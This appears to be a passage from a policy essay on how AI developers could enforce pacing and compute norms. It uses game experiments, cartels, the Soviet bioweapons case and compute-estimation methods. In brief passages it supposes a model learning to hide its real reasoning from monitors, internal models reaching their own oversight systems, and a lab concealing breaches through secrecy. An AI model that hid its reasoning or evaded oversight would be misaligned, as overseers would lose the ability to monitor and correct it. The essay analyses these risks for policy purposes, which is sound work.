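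Given the payoffs, cooperation could in theory survive only in the first treatment. More than half of the players in that treatment understood the better evidence and used it, mostly by ending cooperation permanently at the first mismatch. But overall, players in the first treatment cooperated no more than the control group, whose members gave one another the benefit of the doubt. AI developers with a reliable detector might likewise end a useful arrangement over one proven breach that they would have overlooked if it were only a rumour. This is a reason for them to agree on penalties before monitoring improves.

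Letting players talk helped more. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, had 458 people play with perfect, public or private monitoring. Some could never chat, some could chat only before the first round, and some could chat before every round. A single chat at the start raised cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring, but the effect wore off quickly when signals were noisy. Cooperation stayed high under noise only when players could talk before every round. Many honestly told their partners which signals they had seen, as Kandori and Matsushima's model requires, and talking also made players more lenient.

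### Gossip and exclusion

In all these games the victim of a breach meets the cheat again. When partners keep changing, as in Kandori's model of a community, players cooperate less. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which players met a new partner from their group every round and knew only their own history. Cooperation collapsed even in groups small enough for it to survive in theory. In later experiments, it lasted only in very small groups.

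*Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) added the missing element, news about other people. Its 216 participants played in groups of four, with new partners in each of six rounds. Each round, a player received ten points, worth 2.5 cents each, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four players. A contributor got back only half of each point, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

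Every participant played three versions of the game. In the basic version, they contributed an average of 17.5 points out of 60. In the second, each could send a note about one group member to that person's next partners, and contributions rose to 29.8. In the third, the recipients could also vote to exclude someone from the next round, and contributions reached 42.9, even though excluded players counted as giving nothing. Contributions fell from round to round in the first two versions and rose in the third. Players who came back from exclusion gave 2.9 points more than before, while everyone else gave 0.3 more over the same period.

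This is the best laboratory support for the kind of enforcement that Hobbes and Ellickson described, though gossip had much less effect when groups could not exclude anyone. The gossip was also unusually reliable, because group members saw one another's exact contributions and so wrote each note as eyewitnesses. The writer had nothing to gain by lying, since they would never meet the person they wrote about again in that game. A lab that accuses a rival of cutting corners is usually repeating second-hand information, and it benefits if customers believe the accusation.

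These games also can't show how a company would behave. The participants were mostly students playing for about the price of a meal, and they risked only a low payout. The experimenters told them exactly how often signals would be wrong. Most important for secrecy, players couldn't change the error rate, whereas a company can by labelling research jobs as customer traffic or telling fewer people what a project is for. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a given amount of noise, but not how much noise a cheat would create.

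### How the lysine cartel counted sales

Unlike laboratory games, cartels involve real companies with large sums at stake. Between 1992 and 1995, five producers fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. They were Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of the United States, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon and Cheil of South Korea. Each had an agreed share of the market. As the appeals court recounted in *United States v. Andreas* (2000), the firms reported their monthly sales to Ajinomoto, where a manager compiled the figures. A firm that had sold more than its share by the end of the year was to buy lysine from a firm that had sold less than its share.

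The buy-back did much to deter overselling, which brought little profit if the seller had to hand the extra business back. But it also gave the firms a reason to understate their sales, so the figures needed some check. The five firms sold to the same feed companies and would eventually notice tonnes of lysine that nobody had reported. ADM was a newcomer, and its rivals doubted how much it could produce, so it let people from Ajinomoto tour its plant in Illinois to check. In the citric acid cartel, to which ADM also belonged, outside accountants audited the members' figures.

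Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels. As Aoyagi and colleagues summarise their work, these cartels went to great lengths to share sales figures among members, and used sales between firms to redistribute profits. Secretive rivals will evidently share sales data with each other if they profit from it. However, these cartels were reporting quantities that are easy to measure, such as tonnes of lysine. Labs could copy the scheme fairly directly for a compute limit, by reporting chip-hours and compensating each other for overruns. It is hard to see how they could do the same for a norm requiring "adequate" safeguards, because adequacy has no comparable unit.

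The lysine firms watched one another closely but did not detect the breach that ended their cartel. Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive who attended the meetings, began informing for the FBI in November 1992, and investigators recorded the conspirators for more than two years.

### Suspected cheating at the Sugar Institute

In 2001, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin published *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, a study based on notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute. This trade association included nearly all American cane sugar refiners from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against its practices in 1936. The notes are an unusually good record of how a cartel handles suspicion.

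The Institute's members agreed to announce their prices openly and give every customer the same terms, and they standardised their contracts and business practices, but the Institute did not set prices or output. These rules made secret discounts easier to spot, because there were fewer legitimate reasons for one customer to pay less than another. The firms used their meetings to work out whether an odd transaction was cheating or had an innocent explanation. A refiner that planned something unusual could also explain it to the others beforehand, so they wouldn't mistake it for a breach.

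Some refiners cheated anyway, but the others mostly answered with limited retaliation and kept the agreement going, whereas firms in Green and Porter's model would have gone straight to a price war. AI developers could easily apply part of the lesson. If every lab published its safety tests in the same format, an omission would stand out. A lab that told the others about a large chip purchase in advance would also cause fewer false alarms.

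### Why cartels end

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that new competitors and changes in market conditions were bigger problems than cheating. This suggests that undetected cheating is not the main weakness of informal agreements. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Successful cartels had some organisation, often a trade association, that collected information and let members renegotiate. Dvorak and Fehrler note that Levenstein and Suslow also credit regular communication with building trust.

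In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities if they had a compensation scheme, and more likely to if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble rather than a cause, since members of a failing cartel have more cheating to respond to. Still, the pattern fits the laboratory finding that groups keep cooperating despite noisy signals by not punishing every apparent violation.

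For AI, this is a reason to worry somewhat less about hidden breaches and more about other causes of failure. A pacing agreement might fail even if every signatory complies, because a company that never signed it catches up or a technical advance makes the terms obsolete.

All of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught, or that operated openly when they were legal. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that American authorities had a 13 to 17 per cent chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. They worked from detected cases, so the true figure for all cartels may well be lower. The sample probably also over-represents cartels that kept records, because records of rivals' sales are strong evidence in court. This could explain some of the apparent link between careful monitoring and success. Firms that colluded informally and left no written records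 are mostly missing, as are agreements that collapsed before investigators heard of them.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike a cartel, a secret weapons programme has no customers who might expose it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was among its original sponsors. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a breach may complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

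Around the time the treaty came into force, the Soviet government built up a much larger weapons programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The cover worked because equipment such as fermenters can grow bacteria for either vaccines or weapons, and a satellite photograph of the building cannot show which.

A strong sign did appear in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can cause anthrax, and some Western scientists, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. The argument went on until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994, a team led by Meselson showed that the victims had been in a narrow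 zone downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments changed their minds because of Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to Paris. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had assumed, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in October 1992. He confirmed Pasechnik's account and added details of large-scale work on anthrax and smallpox. Specialists dispute some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, but the programme's existence is beyond doubt.

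Detection took about fourteen and a half years from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection, or about seventeen and a half years from its opening for signature. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. By Stigler's formula, if each of 30,000 people had even a one in 10,000 chance a year of talking to a foreign government, there was a 95 per cent chance that somebody would talk within the first year. But their chances of talking were not independent. The same secret police watched them all, few could travel, and many knew only their own part of the work.

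Detection didn't bring prompt punishment either. In 1990, Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. When their experts visited four institutes in January 1991, their hosts had hidden equipment and rehearsed cover stories, according to Alibek. The visitors left with stronger suspicions but no confession.

Alibek also reported that Soviet officials had told themselves the Americans were cheating too. He joined a return visit to American sites in December 1991 and wrote that it convinced him there was no American programme. So each side was wrong about the other for years. If the Soviet Union had promised to comply only as long as the United States did, it could have broken that promise in good faith because its officials thought the Americans were cheating.

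### When inspection itself is a danger

Stronger inspection would make cheating easier to detect, but states have often refused it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival does the same, and the monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating in time. But monitoring that reveals a state's weapons also tends to reveal where they are, how the state protects them and what it lacks, which the rival can use in an attack. If any monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a complying state can safely disclose, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

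One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons fairly early but kept obstructing the United Nations inspectors. American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and some of the sites that American and British aircraft bombed in December 1998 belonged to those services, so his fear of inspectors was reasonable. To outsiders, the obstruction looked like proof that he was still hiding weapons, and this false alarm had very large consequences.

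The same problem could arise between AI labs. Suppose that deterring a breach takes a 22 per cent chance of detection per quarter, as in the first example in the previous section. A review of Lab A's electricity bills would give a 5 per cent chance and reveal nothing of value. A review of its code and job logs would give a 40 per cent chance, but it would also reveal training methods to a rival, and keeping those secret is worth more to Lab A than the whole agreement. If there is no option between the two, Lab A will refuse the code and log review, the only one that would deter a breach, whether or not it is honest.

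In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly out of a similar concern that it might expose companies' confidential information. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is easier to avoid when the inspector is not the rival, because an outside evaluator can tell Lab B that Lab A is within the limit without revealing how Lab A trains its models. Even so, developers that admit evaluators have wanted a right to redact the evaluators' reports.

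### What carries over to AI developers

| Case | What AI developers share with it | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Games with noisy signals | Repeated dealings among a few players, and doubt about what a bad sign means | A known error rate, and a clean slate when each game ends |
| Gossip and exclusion | Staff who talk, and cooperation that peers can withdraw | Exact first-hand knowledge of what others did, and informants with no stake |
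| Lysine cartel | Few firms, and an input (chip-hours) that they could count | A compensation scheme, and buyers who would notice hidden output |
| Sugar Institute | Regular meetings, and some shared standards | Practices uniform enough to make a departure obvious |
| Soviet biological weapons | Dual-use facilities, and work that outsiders cannot see | Secret police and closed borders, so staff can leave and join a rival |
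| Arms inspections | Secrets that an inspector could carry away | The threat of a military attack on whoever opens up |

The last two rows are the most encouraging for AI. Lab A cannot stop its engineers from resigning, and it would risk only its profits by opening its logs, whereas Saddam Hussein was risking his life. The lysine row is less encouraging because a cartel member gains from cheating only by selling something, and every sale creates a witness outside the firm. If a lab secretly trains a model and uses it only for its own research, it sells nothing, so the only witnesses are its employees.

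## What frontier developers keep out of sight

Most secrecy at AI companies has ordinary business reasons and breaks no promise. Outsiders therefore can't treat secrecy as a sign of guilt, and a company that breaks a norm can hide it behind the same secrecy. "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," according to the summary of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In particular, companies hide their methods, unannounced training runs, unpublished findings about their models' abilities, and the work their models do in-house before outsiders have access to them.

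### Trade secrets

Leading AI companies once published their methods much as university researchers do. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, the sources of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, was the turning point. It contained about a hundred pages of test results and safety discussion, but nothing about the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected that to change. Other companies became more guarded too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back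 some strategically important papers for six months.

Competition gives developers a legitimate reason for secrecy. A training method may be very expensive to discover but cost almost nothing to copy, so a company that publishes one gives its rivals the results of experiments they didn't pay for. Even a progress chart can help them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text, and wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because competitors would get a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic invited METR in as an evaluator but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

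The other legitimate reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has most of what it takes to run the model without having paid to train it. As METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out, this danger lasts as long as the weights exist, even if the company stops using the model, and keeping the model secret gives some protection. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. A thief who wants to reach the frontier needs the newest internal model, so companies have good reason to say least about their most advanced models.

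Trade secrecy can hide breaches of norms about how to train models. Suppose developers agreed never to reward a model for how acceptable its written reasoning looks, because the model might learn to hide its real reasoning from whoever monitors it. Customers probably wouldn't notice if a company broke that rule. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses an episode in which training exposed models' reasoning to grading. The public could read about it because Anthropic described it in its August 2026 risk report.

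Secrecy also hurts labs that follow the norm. If rivals suspect that a surprisingly strong model came from breaking a compute limit, a lab that stayed within the limit may be unable to prove it without revealing the method that put it ahead.

### Training runs that nobody announces

Outsiders can see data centres and sometimes estimate how much power they draw, but they can't see what the chips are being used for. A released model shows that a training run took place, but many runs lead to nothing public. A company may abandon a run halfway because the results disappoint, or train small models to test an idea. It may also finish a model and use it only to write practice problems for a later model or grade that model's answers. Some of the hidden model's ability then ends up in a product, whose users can't tell where it came from.

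METR's assessment of Anthropic listed four models that the company had never released, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, while the fourth dated from 2022, about four years before the assessment. Anthropic was quicker to disclose one of the newer models, Model 2. As Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) noted, the company described it in its August risk report, about a month after the model finished training.

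Companies probably keep quiet about most training runs for ordinary commercial reasons. Disclosing a failed experiment would show rivals which ideas to avoid, and customers who know that a better model is coming may put off buying the current one. But the same silence would also hide a breach of a compute limit, or of OpenAI's rule that a model of Critical capability needs safeguards during development. Outsiders would see no sign of the breach, so they couldn't begin to enforce the norm informally.

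Secrecy also makes restraint hard to prove. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on the security of its weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Rivals don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started, so they can't verify the delay. Amodei may well be telling the truth, but a company that only pretended to wait would look the same from outside, so rivals have little reason to respond with a delay of their own.

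The size of a training run doesn't reveal much either. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders tended to assume. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number as the threshold for a frontier model. A company could therefore train a leading model below that threshold, while using less of the electricity that might attract attention.

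Rivals who can't see one another's runs may also imagine some that never took place, much as Soviet officials imagined an American weapons programme.

### Capabilities that companies find and don't publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies write in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

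This was probably the right way to handle it. Security researchers normally tell the people who can fix a flaw before everyone else, because publishing an attack method helps attackers at once, while defenders need time. Both companies expect their own moves to the new standards to continue into the first half of 2027.

For some part of what the companies call "recent months", at least two labs had models that could find new flaws in widely used cryptography. Other developers, however, could have learned this only from a leak, a government contact or similar results of their own. The two companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders still can't tell how long the ability stayed secret.

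Nothing suggests that either company broke a norm here. But the first evidence that a model has crossed a safety framework's threshold for, say, hacking ability is a test result inside the company. Executives could apply the required safeguards, or they could decide that the test was flawed and carry on without them. If they carry on, the sign of the breach is clear, but it doesn't reach the people who could respond. The US government could have responded to the cryptographic discoveries because the companies told it about them, but rival labs could not have.

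Rivals also struggle to check a model that its developer has only partly disclosed. In 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers wrote that August that the company would not release the model for months. Rivals then knew about the model's mathematical ability but could not test it for other abilities, including any that a safety framework might cover.

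Developers sometimes don't know what their own systems can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies may discover a system's abilities by using it in-house rather than through systematic tests beforehand. A company that never tested for a dangerous ability can truthfully say that it found none. Outsiders can't tell an ability the company missed from one it concealed, so a norm against concealment works much better with a duty to test.

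### Models at work inside the company

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluator Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They give two reasons to expect more of it. First, AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more in-house than on sale. Second, in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything, a company gains by keeping competitors from using the model or learning about it.

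They also argue that internal models may have weaker protections. A company can start using a model at any stage of its safety work, even before adding the restrictions that customers face. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, so staff may prefer to work without them, and internal use involves no outside customers who might leave if something goes wrong. Meanwhile, an internal model might have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and perhaps to the systems meant to oversee it.

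Much of this is reasoning from incentives, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They found only a few public examples of long internal use. More have appeared since, including some from the companies themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, contains charts with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. Kaplan (2026) says that labs rarely share this kind of data.

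机器之心 reports the models' results on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The three models scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 179.4. The September and November models both beat it, and the November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) excludes from its trend line. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model. According to 机器之心's figures, the unreleased model scored 0.732 and Astra 0.761 on a measure of prediction error, where lower is better.

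The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say Anthropic had been using it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, dates the start of that use to 24 February and says the public still couldn't use the model four months later.

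| Model | Finished or in internal use | What the public got, and when | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Anthropic model, "as capable as ChatGPT" according to an employee | May 2022 | First public Claude model, March 2023 | About 10 months | Stix and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 6 months | Stix and colleagues |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-copying system | Late 2022 | Made public, early 2024 | Over a year | Stix and colleagues |
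| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Announcement, April 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Maheshwari and colleagues; *Beware delaying public deployment* |
| Anthropic internal model | August 2026 | No release by 4 December | Over 3 months so far | 机器之心 |
| Anthropic internal model | September 2026 | No release by 4 December | Over 2 months so far | 机器之心 |
| OpenAI internal model | November 2026 | No release by 4 December | About a month at most so far | 机器之心 |

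These gaps aren't strictly comparable. Some run to an announcement and others to a release, and a date on a chart may mark the end of training or the start of use. Developers also spent part of each gap on safety testing, which most people would want. The table has the same weakness as cartel records, because it includes only models that somebody disclosed.

Brinton's November 2026 post, *If it's not safe for the public*, gives a better summary, using METR's data on when most Anthropic employees could first use each model. Between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 index points. Anthropic's public models gained 7.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September, or about 2.5 a month, so a 5-point lead is about two months of progress. This conversion is rough, because METR's and Kaplan's figures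 for the same model differ by about 3 points.

Internal use of a model could hide a breach of Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 day wait, or of the monitoring that the White House Accord requires. Rivals will often learn about the model eventually, because the company wants to sell it, but by then it may already have helped to build the next one. Some models may never go on sale. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence, so everything it builds before that could stay in-house.

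The models that companies hold back may be the ones that most need watching, if the staff who spoke to Axios are right. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. A company may still be using a model that it declines to release on safety grounds.

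### What a head start is worth when AI does the research

A model that does AI research is useful to its developer from the first day, while one that only answers customers' questions earns little before release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in a September 2026 post that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that some plans had moved forward by six months (quoted in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026). Sottiaux is an executive praising his company's product, and shipping dates are a loose measure of productivity, but it is believable that the model sped up the company's work.

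Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day and have agreed to wait 90 days before using them to build successors. Lab A secretly starts at once. It gains the equivalent of 9 extra days of work if the model raises research speed by 10 per cent, and 90 extra days if the model doubles it. In the simplest deterrence formula, the chance of detection needed to deter a breach rises in proportion to the gain. So if a 5 per cent chance per quarter is just enough to deter a breach that gains 9 days, a 50 per cent chance is needed to deter one that gains 90.

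The lead can then grow. Suppose that by day 90 Lab A has a successor that works at four times the original speed, and the lab breaks the rule again. Over the next 90 days, it does 360 days' worth of work at the original speed. Lab B, now free to use its own new model, does 180. Lab A's lead grows from 90 days of work to 270, and it would keep most of that even if the other labs found out and cut it off.

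Real research won't follow these numbers, because experiments still take time and chips, and successors don't arrive on schedule. But the doubling is plausible. 新智元 reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as before October 2025.

Automation may also reduce the number of people who know what a project is for and could talk about it. By mid-August 2026, according to Liberty, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. An agent's day isn't equivalent to a person's, and people still set the tasks, but a project that once took thirty engineers might take five.

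### The dispute over delayed release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's release as a precaution can backfire if work inside the company continues at full speed. A model that does AI research helps determine the goals of its successors. If it has bad goals, or serves only a few people's interests, its successors may inherit the problem, and a safety test just before their release could come too late. Delay also widens the gap between internal and public models, which concentrates power in the company and gives everyone else less time to understand the models before they are released. The essay tentatively recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

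Delaying a model's release can slow informal enforcement. A released model is the best evidence rivals have about what a lab has been doing, so every month of delay can add a month to the detection lag. But a long delay doesn't show that a company is hiding something. According to the same essay, the US government delayed the deployment of Claude Fable with export controls and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

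The safety case for delaying release is strongest when attackers could use a model immediately and defenders need time. AI Frontiers calls the period before release an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms can use the new model to find and fix flaws before criminals have access to it. The cryptographic discoveries are an extreme example, since releasing a model that can find such flaws, without safeguards, would be reckless while banks and governments still rely on the affected cryptography. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also concedes that prompt release speeds up rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback, which means that a policy of prompt release meant to expose racing might also cause some of it.

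Others would make internal use depend on release. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the model to be publicly available throughout, for at least 90 days. A company could still hold back a dangerous model, as long as it didn't use that model to build the next one.

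Patel's version would be easier to check than Amodei's because release dates are public. But a company's first use of a model to develop its successor would still be private. The rule would also make cheating more tempting, because a lab with a model too dangerous to release could not use it for that work at all.

Developers have options between full release and silence. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to users in trusted access programmes. *Beware delaying public deployment* expresses doubt that giving access to a few partners brings most of the benefits of a public release. That doubt seems right when the benefit is helping society adapt.

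To catch a breach, rivals need to know that a model exists, but they don't need to use it. A company could announce the model on the day internal use begins, much as Maheshwari and colleagues want a risk report whenever a substantially more capable model goes into internal use. An announcement would remove most of the lag before rivals learn of the model, and it wouldn't give attackers anything to work with, although it might alarm competitors into going faster. Neither an announcement nor a public release would reveal what the model is working on.

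## What rivals and analysts can measure from outside

Outsiders can observe some of a developer's activity without its permission, even if it announces nothing. They can study its purchases of chips and electricity, satellite photos of its sites, and the models it sells, which anybody can test. Together, this evidence shows roughly how much computing power the developer has, but reveals much less about what it does with that power.

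### Estimating the size of a training run

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute when companies don't publish it. Its guide, *Estimation*, describes three methods. The most direct is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the run achieved. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30 to 50 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

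Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that Epoch AI assumes. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30 per cent utilisation the total is:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

At 50 per cent utilisation, it would be 1.35 × 10²². If utilisation were the only unknown, Epoch AI would call the estimate "Confident", meaning a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is within a factor of three, in this case between about 2.7 × 10²¹ and 2.4 × 10²².

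Frontier developers no longer publish how many chips they train on or for how long, so analysts have to guess every term in the calculation. Suppose they estimate that a lab used 25,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The lowest guesses give a total of 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the highest give 5.2 × 10²⁶, so the analysts couldn't tell whether the lab had crossed a limit of 10²⁶. Real estimates can be even less precise. Epoch AI rates its figure for GPT-4 "Speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

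The second method counts the operations directly. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Outsiders usually know neither figure for a frontier model, though the price of its answers gives some clue to the number of parameters.

The third method estimates a model's compute from its test scores. Analysts plot scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would explain the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model's developer gets about the same scores from a given amount of compute as the others did. A lab that has found a better training method will therefore appear to have used more compute than it did.

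### Data centres, power and money

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show them going up, and analysts can count the cooling units to estimate how much heat a site is designed to remove. Operators also apply for building permits, grid connections and permission to run generators.

Analysts can roughly estimate the number of chips at a site from its power supply. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other overheads. An H100 draws 700 watts, so each one accounts for nearly 1,400 watts of the site's supply, and a 100-megawatt site can power about 73,000 of them.

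These methods can show when public claims about a company's operations are false. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company had applied for a permit for 15. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images showed 33 giving off heat. The images left little room to dispute how many turbines were running, but people still disagreed about whether xAI had broken a rule, because local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and exempt from permits.

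However, those 73,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days at 40 per cent utilisation, or spend the 40 days answering customers' questions, and the building would look the same from outside. A large training run does make the site's power draw swing up and down, because thousands of chips pause together. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), along with ways to smooth them to protect the grid, such as batteries and dummy calculations. An electricity company might spot the swings, but rivals don't normally see its meter readings.

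Public records also miss most of the world's chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat hidden data centres and undeclared use of known ones as separate problems. They class satellite images and open sources as supplements to more robust methods, most of which need access to chips or staff.

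Financial records show how much developers spend on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Analysts can also use suppliers' figures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the same quarter. Some developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so the company that buys the chips may not be the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns.

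An investor reading accounts with totals this large would have no reason to notice the cost of one training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. The 40 million chip-hours that Lab A hid would cost even less, at $80 million.

### The correction of December 2026

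On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of its training compute. Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said that most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that this applies even to some that set new records. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another founder, added that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The figure would be much less informative if it excluded reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a further clarification that this stage is included.

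Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model, so it is impossible to mark every estimate right or wrong. Some comparisons are still possible:

| Estimate | Operations | Basis | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (range 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶) | Anthropic's comments on cost | Consistent with what Anthropic has said |
| Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶, "Speculative" | Assumed growth from earlier Claude models | Untested, since the model dates from 2025 |
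| Vladimir Nesov, Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10²⁶ | Prices and assumed running costs | Nesov now suggests a much lower figure |
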